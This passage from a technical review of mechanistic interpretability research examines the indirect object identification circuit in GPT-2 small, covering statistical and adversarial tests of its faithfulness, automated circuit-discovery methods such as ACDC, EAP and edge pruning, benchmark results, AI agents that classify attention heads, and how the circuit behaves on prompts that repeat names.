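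The number of heads in a circuit depends on the test as well. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the outputs of some heads with their outputs from another prompt, and measured how often the model then gave the other prompt's answer. The paper tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small on 2,048 pairs of prompts. Replacing three heads was enough to produce the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. No single head or pair was enough, even in a search of all 144 heads.

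This is consistent with the 26-head circuit. The test of the three heads leaves the rest of the model working normally, so those heads only have to carry the choice of name at some point in the computation. In the faithfulness test, the circuit's heads have to do all the attention work that depends on the names.

### Statistical tests of the circuit

A score such as 87% is hard to judge without a comparison. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for this purpose and applied them to six published circuits. They represented each circuit as a set of connections between components, including MLPs. For IOI, they replaced the activations on connections outside the circuit with activations from three-name prompts. The IOI circuit failed all three of their strict tests.

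The equivalence test compares the circuit with the model on each prompt. If they perform equally well, each should have the higher logit difference on about half of the prompts, and Shi and colleagues accepted anything from 40% to 60%. The circuit had the higher logit difference on 24%. It still came closer to half than the three other circuits found in trained models, which outperformed their models on 3% to 10% of inputs.

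The independence test knocks out the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. If the circuit contained everything relevant to the task, the logit differences of what remained would be unrelated to those of the intact model. The two were related ($p = 0.01$), so the rest of the model must contain some information about the task. The test doesn't show how much.

The minimality test checks a circuit for unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one connection from that path, and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this 10,000 times to learn how much a presumably irrelevant connection matters. Some connections in the IOI circuit mattered no more than these random additions.

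The researchers could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness. As they removed more, faithfulness sometimes improved before getting worse again, which they attribute to complications such as the negative name movers. This is compatible with the 2022 minimality result, because every head can matter in some situation even if some connections between heads don't.

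Of the six circuits, only the two that researchers had deliberately built into a model satisfied all three criteria. Because these criteria are demanding, Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% as many connections as the whole model. Removing it also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size.

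The second comparison is flawed, however. Removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing all of the model's connections, which should not happen if damage measures how much of the mechanism is gone. The problem disappeared with zero ablation, so the replacement activations probably caused it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues later found the same pattern when they replaced whole heads. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore not enough to judge its quality.

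### The worst prompts

A circuit can match the model well on average but still fail badly on rare prompts. To look for such prompts, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, paired each of 1,000 IOI prompts with each of 1,000 three-name prompts. They measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's for all million pairs.

The IOI circuit's divergence from the model averaged 5.15 across pairs, with a maximum of 14.64. A published circuit for a different task, predicting the end year of an event, had an average of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31, so the IOI circuit's average divergence was about as large as the other circuit's maximum.

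The test is stricter than the original in two ways. The circuit has to match the probabilities of all words, not only the two names. The replacement activations could also come from a sentence with a different object and place, which adds false information about both.

Many of the worst pairs involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active in such contexts. They didn't trace those parts, and their prompts used only eight objects. But their finding was an early sign that the object matters, although the three-step algorithm ignores it.

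### Does the circuit make the same mistakes?

GPT-2 small rarely prefers the wrong name, so a circuit can agree with it almost all the time without reproducing any of its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that the model made 884 errors on 100,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that always chose the IO name would agree with the model on 99.1% of these prompts and reproduce none of the errors.

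They therefore measured agreement separately on prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. They tested the 26-head circuit on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the other prompts, using three ways of replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit. The faithfulness score in this table is 0 for a circuit with no heads and 1 for the whole model.

| Replacement | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
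|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ABC prompts | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| One ABC prompt | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Constants trained to match the model | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |

With averaged activations, the circuit scores almost perfectly on the usual measure but gives the right answer on about 85% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. With activations from a single ABC prompt, it reproduces more of the model's errors. But it also makes mistakes on nearly 9% of the prompts that the model gets right, so some of the additional agreement is probably accidental.

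Close calls, where a small inaccuracy in the circuit could reverse the answer, explain very little of why the circuit agrees with the model less often on the model's errors than on its correct answers. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues matched 805 of the errors with correct answers for which the model had a similarly small preference between the names. With averages as the replacement, the circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct answers and only 14.8% of the matched errors.

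The circuits that automated searches found on IOI also missed most of the model's errors under the same ablation, so the problem isn't unique to a circuit assembled by hand.

### Adding the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues next tried to recover the errors by adding heads to the circuit. They considered all 144 heads at 25 kinds of position, such as END, the IO name or a fixed distance before the end. Excluding the 26 nodes already in the circuit, this gave 3,574 possible additions.

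At each step, they used gradients to estimate which additions would help most, then measured the exact effect of the best candidates on all 42,584 training prompts. The search rewarded agreement on errors, and penalised large circuits and any loss of more than half a percentage point in agreement on correct answers. They used a separate set of 17,416 prompts, with different pairs of names, to choose the final circuit and remove unnecessary additions.

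The result had 63 additional nodes, or 89 in total. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, the larger circuit did much better on the errors:

| | Original circuit | With 63 more nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the model is wrong | 14.2% | 75.1% |
| Agreement when the model is right | 99.34% | 98.93% |

Adding heads could raise error agreement just by making the circuit less accurate, so Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they added random nodes with a similar structure, and the resulting circuits reproduced 17.3% to 41.3% of the errors (median 29.3%).

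The other control used the original circuit with a constant added to the logit of the S name. The constant was chosen so that the circuit agreed with the model on correct answers as often as the larger circuit did. This control reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. Since a general bias towards the repeated name can't produce the same improvement, the 63 nodes must contain information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

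With activations from ABC prompts instead of averages, adding the nodes still raised agreement on errors from 40.9% to 60.9% and on correct answers from 91.4% to 97.7%.

The loss is larger than it looks from the percentages, because correct answers are much more common than errors. With averages, the larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors but lost agreement on 106 correct answers. In a further check on 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the search's intended limit of half a point. The circuit also more than tripled in size and still missed a quarter of the errors.

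### How object words change the inhibition signal

Zhang and colleagues then studied the 137 newly reproduced errors to find out what the original circuit was missing. In one example, the prompt is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The original circuit correctly answers "Sara", but GPT-2 small and the larger circuit both rank "Courtney" higher.

In many of these errors, information about the object changes what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. Three experiments support this account:

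1. They took the change in what the S-inhibition heads copy from S2 and inserted it into the original circuit, but only into the queries of the name movers and their negative and backup versions. The original circuit then gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts.
2. They ran the larger circuit on the original prompts, but replaced what the added heads copy from the object's position with what they would copy if the object were "snack". The attention of those heads stayed the same. This restored the right answer on 107 prompts.
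3. They repeated the replacement while holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed. Of the 107 corrections, 68 disappeared.

The first experiment shows that the circuit's own heads can produce the error if they receive a different inhibition signal. The third shows that the object often acts through this signal, though 39 of the corrections didn't depend on it. The experiments don't show which property of a word like "bone" causes the change.

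That question may be hard to answer from correlations. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi investigated why GPT-2 small nearly always failed on prompts about "the keys", they found a sparse autoencoder feature that was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. It was labeled as a feature for cryptographic keys, which suggested that the model was confusing two meanings of the word. But when they removed the feature, the success rate on these prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

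Their stricter score doesn't only compare the two names, so these failures may also have a different cause from the errors Zhang and colleagues traced.

### How early heads change the name movers' keys

Some errors involve a change at the IO name. The additions include five heads from the first layer (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10) at that position. Their outputs pass through later MLPs and change the keys that the name movers use to find the name. The name movers then attend less to the right name, while the negative name movers attend more to it. Both changes favour the wrong answer. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the model prefers "Vanessa" to the right answer, "Katie".

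Inserting only the changed keys at the IO position into the original circuit made it give the model's wrong answer on 35 of the 137 prompts. Inserting the changed keys at either mention of the subject, or at all the remaining positions, reproduced none of the errors.

The 2022 search was likely to miss this effect because it covered only the name movers' queries, not their keys. Two of the five heads, 0.1 and 0.10, were already in the circuit as duplicate token heads, but only at the S2 position.

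An effect that depends on the IO name could also help explain why the errors in ronakrm's tests cluster on particular names.

The effects on keys and on the inhibition signal overlap. Changing the queries reproduced 120 of the 137 errors and changing the keys reproduced 35, so both changes must have reproduced the error on at least 18 prompts.

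## Automated searches for the same circuit

The manual search for the IOI circuit involved many decisions, such as which receivers to test, which of their inputs to patch, and how large an effect had to be to count. Automated searches replace most of these decisions with a score for every connection and a rule for which connections to keep. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides circuit research into three steps. Researchers choose a task and a metric, choose the units that will be the graph's nodes, and patch activations until only the important part of the graph remains. The algorithms automate the third step, but people still have to work out what the remaining heads do.

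For GPT-2 small, the nodes are usually the heads and MLPs, with separate query, key and value inputs for each head, which gives about 32,000 edges. The graph includes the MLPs, which the manual search left running as usual. But each edge normally covers all token positions at once, so the result doesn't show, for example, that head 5.5 matters at S2.

### ACDC: deleting one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues called their algorithm Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC). It starts with the whole graph and works backward from the output:

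1. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value on a counterfactual prompt.
2. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the remaining graph.
3. If the increase is below a threshold $\tau$, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

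With $G$ for the full model and $H$ for the graph that remains so far, ACDC deletes edge $e$ if

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Manual path patching changes one connection in an otherwise intact model, whereas ACDC tests each edge with all previously deleted edges still removed. This difference matters when heads can replace each other. In the OR circuit, noising one head at a time reveals neither A nor B. If ACDC tested A's edge first, it would delete it because B still works, then keep B's edge because nothing could replace it. ACDC would therefore find only one of the two heads, the one it tested second.

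On 50 IOI prompts from a single template, with ABC prompts as the counterfactuals, ACDC kept nine heads at a threshold of 0.0575. All nine belong to the 26-head manual circuit and are enough to do the task, but they don't include the negative name movers. At a threshold of about 0.004, ACDC kept 443 edges and found the negative name movers, but it also kept several heads outside the manual circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

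When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, they found no negative name movers at any threshold. Removing one of these heads raises the logit difference, so an algorithm designed to keep it high will always discard the head.

They also compared ACDC with two pruning methods that they adapted to find circuits. Subnetwork Probing learns which components to keep, and HISP ranks components using gradients. The table shows how well each method recovered the edges of the IOI circuit found by hand, measured by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is roughly the probability that a method ranks an edge in the circuit above one outside it, so random ranking would score about 0.5.

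| Replacement | Metric | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC prompt | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| ABC prompt | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Zero | KL divergence | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Zero | Logit difference | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |

ACDC was best in only one of the four settings, and in another it did worse than chance. With automated search, researchers no longer have to judge individual heads, but they still have to choose the metric, the replacement activations and the threshold.

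### Edge attribution patching: estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) avoided this in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* by estimating the effects from gradients. Let $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{cf}}$ be what an edge carries on the clean and counterfactual prompts, and let $L$ be the logit difference. The estimated effect of noising the edge is

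$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{cf}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

The gradient measures how quickly the logit difference responds to a small change in the edge, and the formula treats this rate as constant over the whole change. Edge attribution patching (EAP) computes this score for every edge and keeps those with the largest absolute values, so negative name movers can stay in the circuit.

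EAP needs two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass to compute the gradients. A single backward pass is enough because a receiver's input is the sum of its incoming edges, so all of those edges share the same gradient. Patching every edge exactly would take about 32,000 forward passes for each pair of prompts.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on IOI and two other tasks and found that EAP was better on average at recovering the circuits researchers had found by hand. On IOI, only six edges outside the manual circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

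This success came despite inaccurate estimates. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. On IOI, the estimated effect of removing an edge was mostly negative for edges from name movers and mostly positive for edges from negative name movers. The scores for the four earlier roles, from previous token to S-inhibition heads, were centred on zero. A cutoff on the size of the score therefore probably favours heads at the end of the circuit over those that detect the repeated name.

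### Integrated gradients: looking between the two prompts

A gradient can be zero even when an edge matters. Suppose the logit difference equals a head's signal, up to a maximum of 1, and the signal is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Noising the head lowers the logit difference from 1 to 0. But a small change to a signal of 2 doesn't change the logit difference, so the gradient is zero and EAP gives the head a score of zero.

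Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) addressed this problem in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* with a variant called EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ steps and averages the gradients. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, the score is

$$(a_u^{\text{cf}} - a_u^{\text{clean}})^\top\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\left(x_{\text{cf}} + \tfrac{k}{m}(x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{cf}})\right)$$

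where $a_u$ is the sender's output, $x$ stands for the embeddings, and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the receiver's input.

If the signal in the example changes in proportion to the blend, five steps give signals of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients at these steps are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. Multiplying this average by the change in the signal, −2, gives −0.8, close to the true effect of −1.

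Blending also lets researchers use KL divergence as the metric. EAP fails with this metric because the intact model's divergence from itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient on the clean prompt is zero and every edge gets a score of zero. Hanna and colleagues used five steps, which makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP. Averaging the gradients on the clean and counterfactual prompts worked about as well on five of their six tasks.

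EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than EAP on several tasks, but not on IOI. With logit difference as the metric, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on exact patching scores quickly passed 80%.

### Edge pruning: choosing the edges together

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge separately, so they can't take into account which other edges will be missing from the final circuit. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat the choice of edges as a training problem. They leave the model's weights unchanged and give every edge from $j$ to $i$ a number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. The input to component $i$ becomes

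$$\sum_j \left(z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\right)$$

where $y_j$ is the sender's output in the current run and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the counterfactual prompt. Training adjusts all these numbers together to keep the KL divergence from the model low while removing as many edges as possible. At the end, each number is rounded to 0 or 1.

The next table compares the methods on IOI prompts from 30 templates. Every circuit keeps about 3.4% of the edges. Lower KL divergence is better.

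| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

The ACDC and EAP circuits did worse than choosing at random between the two names, which gives a divergence of 0.69. The methods performed much more similarly on prompts from a single template, like those in the original ACDC experiments. Good results on one template can therefore overstate how well a method handles the task as a whole.

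Edge pruning needs more memory than the gradient methods, but Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to a 13-billion-parameter model on a logic task. They found two circuits, with 1,041 and 1,464 of the model's 3.9 million edges, and interpreted only a small part of the larger one.

### Why overlap with the manual circuit is a doubtful standard

The version of the manual IOI circuit that Conmy and colleagues used to grade the algorithms has 1,041 edges, most of which don't come from individual experiments. Wang and colleagues described connections between groups of heads, so Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next. They also added all the connections between these heads, the MLPs, the input and the output. An algorithm can therefore lose points for omitting an edge that nobody has shown to matter, and Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the reference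 circuit isn't fully reliable.

The manual search also mostly noised one connection at a time. An algorithm that misses the same parts of the circuit may match the manual result better than one that finds parts the manual search missed.

A circuit can closely match the manual one and still fail. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the manual IOI circuit's nodes, and its faithfulness was 0%. A few missing edges can cause this. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP circuits failed largely because they lacked the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP.

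Models with a known circuit offer a fairer test. A tool called Tracr turns short programs into small transformers, so researchers know which edges the program needs. Edge pruning recovered the circuits of two such models perfectly. ACDC did too with zero ablation, but it did poorly with counterfactual prompts. Success on these tiny models may not carry over to a trained language model.

### Benchmark results on IOI

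Mueller and colleagues based their benchmark mainly on faithfulness instead of overlap. They define faithfulness $f$ so that it is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full model. To avoid depending on one cutoff, they build circuits of ten sizes and measure the average distance from 1:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges. CMD stands for circuit-model distance, and lower is better. For a model they trained to do IOI with a known circuit, the table shows the AUC, where higher is better.

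| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
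| Learned edge mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.74 |
| Attribution to whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 small, but it did worse than chance at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer prompts because it is slow. It also tests each edge separately, which can poorly predict the effect of removing many edges at once. Information flow routes, which compare what components write and read without intervening on the model, did worse than random scores on Gemma and Llama.

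Methods that select whole components get low scores partly because including one component counts as including all of its outgoing edges. The same rule would lower the score of the manual circuit of 26 heads.

We can learn little about small circuits from the low scores on GPT-2 small. The integral weights all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with less than 2% of the edges account for only 2% of it. Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits of about this size. If faithfulness stayed at 0.6 up to 3% of the edges and was perfect above that, the CMD would be only 0.012.

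A method with a good score may still need a large circuit. Zhang and colleagues looked for circuits that reached 85% faithfulness on IOI, using activations from single ABC prompts as replacements. The smallest EAP-IG circuit they tested that met this threshold had 6,498 edges, a fifth of the graph, while edge pruning needed fewer than 270. When the replacements were averaged activations, the automated circuits reproduced only 11.4% to 41.7% of the model's errors.

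The benchmark remained open to new entries. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

### How much the circuits vary

Unstable scores are a problem for the whole approach. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) studied EAP and its variants and found that small changes in the scores can lead to quite different circuits. Scores vary from prompt to prompt, and the search averages them over a limited sample before applying a cutoff. If two edges have average scores of 0.101 and 0.099 and the cutoff is 0.1, another sample of prompts could easily reverse which one is in the circuit.

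Better estimates wouldn't solve this, because the scores also varied between prompts when the study measured effects exactly on IOI in GPT-2 small. Some of this variation may be real, since different prompts can rely on different mechanisms. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) therefore groups similar prompts before searching for circuits.

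Edge pruning can give different circuits even on the same prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues ran it with 12 random seeds and compared every pair of circuits. The edges that a pair had in common usually made up 50% to 70% of the edges found in at least one of the two. If the two circuits are the same size, each shares about 67% to 82% of its edges with the other. All the circuits for a given task were about equally faithful, so faithfulness can't be used to tell which one is right.

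These figures count every edge equally, so they may overstate the disagreement. The most important edges may be stable, with most of the variation among edges that hardly matter, but neither study settled this.

### Edges are not roles

An automated search might keep an edge from head 5.5 to the value input of head 8.6. This suggests that head 8.6 passes on something that head 5.5 wrote, but it doesn't show whether that is a name, a position or the fact that a token is repeated. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) calls the lack of interpretations the major downside of automated methods. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), explaining a circuit still largely requires human analysis.

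Researchers still need to test heads individually, for example by measuring their copy scores or their attention on repeated random tokens, before they can call head 9.9 a name mover or head 5.5 an induction head. Edge scores can reduce the number of heads that need these tests.

### AI agents that classify heads

Haklay and colleagues tried to automate this remaining work. They gave their agent, which was built on Claude Opus 4.1, the heads of a published circuit and 20 prompts. For IOI in GPT-2 small, these were 18 heads in six roles, excluding the backup name movers. The agent could inspect attention patterns, patch activations, convert internal states into word predictions and write new prompts. In each round, it proposed three to five hypotheses about a head and chose experiments to test them. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

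Claude then grouped the heads at each token position separately, based on the agent's descriptions. Grouping by position reveals part of the answer on IOI, because the previous token heads are the only ones in the circuit that act at S1+1. GPT-5 judged which published role each description matched.

Across six circuits, the agent's explanations often agreed with the published ones, but not consistently. The agent did no better overall than a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one step, so being able to design its own experiments didn't clearly improve the agent's answers.

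Claude's memory of the 2022 paper could have helped it on IOI. From memory alone, it correctly listed the three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads, but it wrongly included heads 1.4 and 2.2 among the duplicate token heads; 1.4 isn't in the circuit, and 2.2 is a previous token head. During the experiments, it never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's terms, though one description of head 9.9 used the phrase "name mover". GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the paper, so it wasn't independent of the paper either.

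When Haklay and colleagues scrambled the experimental results, accuracy dropped sharply only once more than 70% of them were scrambled. The good performance below that level is hard to interpret, because Claude could have been relying on memory or recognising patterns still visible despite the noise.

Some disagreements may reflect problems with the published labels. An earlier study had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head on IOI, but the agent found that on 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. This casts doubt on the label as a general description, although the head could still play that role on IOI prompts.

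Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that doesn't depend on published explanations. If two heads have the same role, swapping their weights should change the model's predictions very little. They swapped the QK and OV weights separately and averaged the resulting changes to get a distance between each pair of heads. They then scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are closer to their own group than to other groups.

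| Grouping of the IOI heads | Score |
|---|---|
| Published roles | 0.21 |
| Agent, average | 0.03 |
| One-step system, average | −0.08 |
| Random groups | −0.28 |

The published roles scored much higher than random groups, which supports the 2022 classification without relying on anyone's description of the heads. But their score of 0.21 is still low, so heads with the same role are far from interchangeable. On IOI in GPT-2 small, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the published roles (a rank correlation of 0.74). In Pythia-160M, the correlation was only 0.03.

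## Whether one circuit covers every wording of the task

The 2022 circuit was found using prompts built on 15 templates, in which Mary appears once and John twice before the answer. The circuit is a much more useful explanation if GPT-2 small uses the same heads for the many other wordings of the same event. Researchers have therefore tested it on prompts that repeat other names, change the order of the names or reword the sentence.

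### When both names are repeated

The three-step algorithm should fail on a prompt that repeats both names, because it discards every repeated name and has none left to output. "Interpretability in the Wild", the 2022 paper that first described the circuit, tested such prompts. In one example, it inserted "Mary had a good day" between an opening in which John and Mary go to the store and a final sentence in which John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The mean logit difference was 1.23, compared with 3.55 on ordinary prompts, and the model preferred "John" on 23.4% of prompts instead of 0.7%.

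The extra length doesn't cause this. When the inserted sentence was about John, so that his name appeared three times, the logit difference was 3.64 and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" on only 0.4% of prompts. Repeating Mary's name therefore interferes with the task, as expected from the algorithm. But even with her name repeated, the model ranked the right name higher on more than three quarters of the prompts, which can't be explained by the algorithm.

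*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* examines what the heads do in such cases. Its DoubleIO prompts insert "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. Its TripleIO prompts also insert "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary appears three times and John twice. A model that discarded the most frequent name would answer "John". The table shows the mean logit difference on 200 prompts of each kind. The last column is for a larger circuit, described below.

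| Prompts | Whole model | 2022 circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model does worse with each additional "Mary", but the 2022 circuit's performance stays about the same. On TripleIO prompts, the circuit's logit difference is more than two and a half times the model's.

The researchers traced this surprising success to how the test works and called the effect S2 hacking. The 2022 circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at S2, the second "John". At all other positions, the test replaces their outputs with averages from other prompts. This erases the signal that "Mary" is also a repeat, so the S-inhibition heads receive a signal only about John, the name the circuit should avoid.

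The attention patterns fit this explanation. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the whole model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit. Duplicate token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 also favour "John" more in the circuit than in the whole model. The other three S-inhibition heads favour the second "John" even in the whole model, which is probably why the model usually gets the answer right.

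To find out how the model solves these prompts, the researchers repeated the path patching search on them. They found no new heads and only had to add connections to the 110 they counted in the original circuit. For DoubleIO, they added ten at the second "Mary", which run through the three duplicate token heads and the two previous token heads. For TripleIO, they added another ten at the third "Mary". The enlarged circuits no longer outperform the model, and reach 77% and 79% of its logit difference, respectively.

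The output of the same detectors supports the right answer at the second "John" but counts against it at the second "Mary".

The researchers describe this result as complete reuse of the circuit's nodes, but that depends on how one counts nodes. Under the 2022 definition, each head at each token position is a separate node, so the heads at the second "Mary" are new nodes. The result is still informative because the model applies the same detectors to both names instead of switching to a different group of heads.

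It's less clear how the model chooses between the two repeated names. Both the model and the enlarged circuit did better on DoubleIO prompts when Mary came first in the opening. The researchers suggest that previous token head 2.2 is a decision point, because it mostly marks whichever name came first, while head 4.11 marks both names about equally. But this seems to predict the opposite result, because if head 2.2 marks "Mary" more strongly, the induction heads should detect more easily that "Mary" is repeated, which should make the model less likely to choose her. The researchers left studying this choice more closely to later work.

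### A repeated name that barely matters

A forum post from August 2026 describes a test in which the extra "Mary" is part of a place name. The prompts open with a line such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park", and John then gives someone a drink. Each prompt has a matched control that replaces only the extra "Mary" with a neutral word, as in "Cedar Park".

Over 128 matched pairs, the extra "Mary" lowered the logit difference by an average of only 0.23. This drop was statistically significant ($p = 0.0024$), but its standard deviation was 0.84, so the extra "Mary" probably raised the logit difference on many pairs. The model preferred the right name on 94.5% of the test prompts and 95.4% of the controls, a difference of about one prompt.

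The duplicate token heads detected the repetition. They put 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention from the "Mary" in "Mary Park" on the first "Mary", compared with almost none from the neutral word. However, the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John". One didn't shift at all, and two shifted noticeably towards the extra "Mary" but still attended more to "John".

So the model can detect that a name is repeated without suppressing it much. For suppression, the S-inhibition heads must also attend to the position where the repetition was detected, which may explain why the three tests gave such different results. In the two tests with an inserted sentence, the extra "Mary" is the subject of that sentence, just as the second "John" is the subject of its clause. In the "Mary Park" test, the extra "Mary" follows "went to" and is not a subject. If the S-inhibition heads attend mainly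 to repeated names that are subjects, they should mostly ignore the "Mary" in "Mary Park".

The word "Park" can't cause them to do so. Attention only runs backwards, so the keys and values at "Mary" are the same whatever word comes next. Any difference has to come from the words before "Mary".

Other explanations are possible because the prompts differ in more than grammar. In "Mary Park", the extra name is closer to the first "Mary". An extra "Mary" also gives the name movers a second copy of the right answer to attend to, so the small average drop could come from two larger effects that nearly cancel. The negative name movers shifted towards the extra "Mary" much more than the name movers did, which could explain some of the drop without any inhibition.

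The test measured attention and logits without patching, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities. A more direct experiment would put the extra "Mary" in several grammatical roles, keep the length fixed, and patch only what the S-inhibition heads read at that position.

Larger models may not have this weakness. When Rai and colleagues inserted a clause in which Mary was talking on the phone, GPT-2 small's accuracy was 68.4%, compared with about 99% on ordinary prompts. With the same clause, Qwen2.5 7B scored 99.8% and Llama-3.1 8B scored 100%.

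### Tracing a single prompt

Changing the order of the names doesn't change who receives the drink, but the model could process the two orders differently. Most circuit searches would miss this difference because they average over many prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) introduce ACC++ (ACC stands for attention-causal communication), which traces a separate circuit for each prompt. It needs only one forward pass and no counterfactual prompt.

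The method starts from the score that a head at position $i$ gives to position $j$ before the softmax. The singular value decomposition splits the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, $u_k$ and $v_k$, each with a strength $\sigma_k$. The score is then a sum over these pairs:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k (x_i^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_j)$$

The residual stream $x_i$ is itself the sum of what all earlier components wrote. The score therefore splits further, into one contribution for each combination of an earlier component and a direction. Franco and colleagues call these contributions candidate signals. To trace a circuit, they follow four steps:

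1. Choose a head that writes directly towards the right answer, and a token it attends to.
2. Split the residual stream at the query position into candidate signals, and do the same on the key side.
3. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight.
4. Remove the signals one at a time, starting with the largest, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the edges of the circuit.

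They then repeat the procedure for the heads that sent those signals, and continue until no more heads are left to trace.

The third step uses the attention weight after the softmax because a signal can raise a token's score without changing where the head attends. Suppose there are only two tokens, and a head gives "Mary" a score of 3 and "John" a score of 1. It then puts 88% of its attention on "Mary". If one signal adds 1 to both scores, removing it leaves the attention unchanged. If another signal adds 2 to the score for "Mary" only, it explains why the head favors "Mary", because removing it makes the scores equal and lowers its share to 50%.

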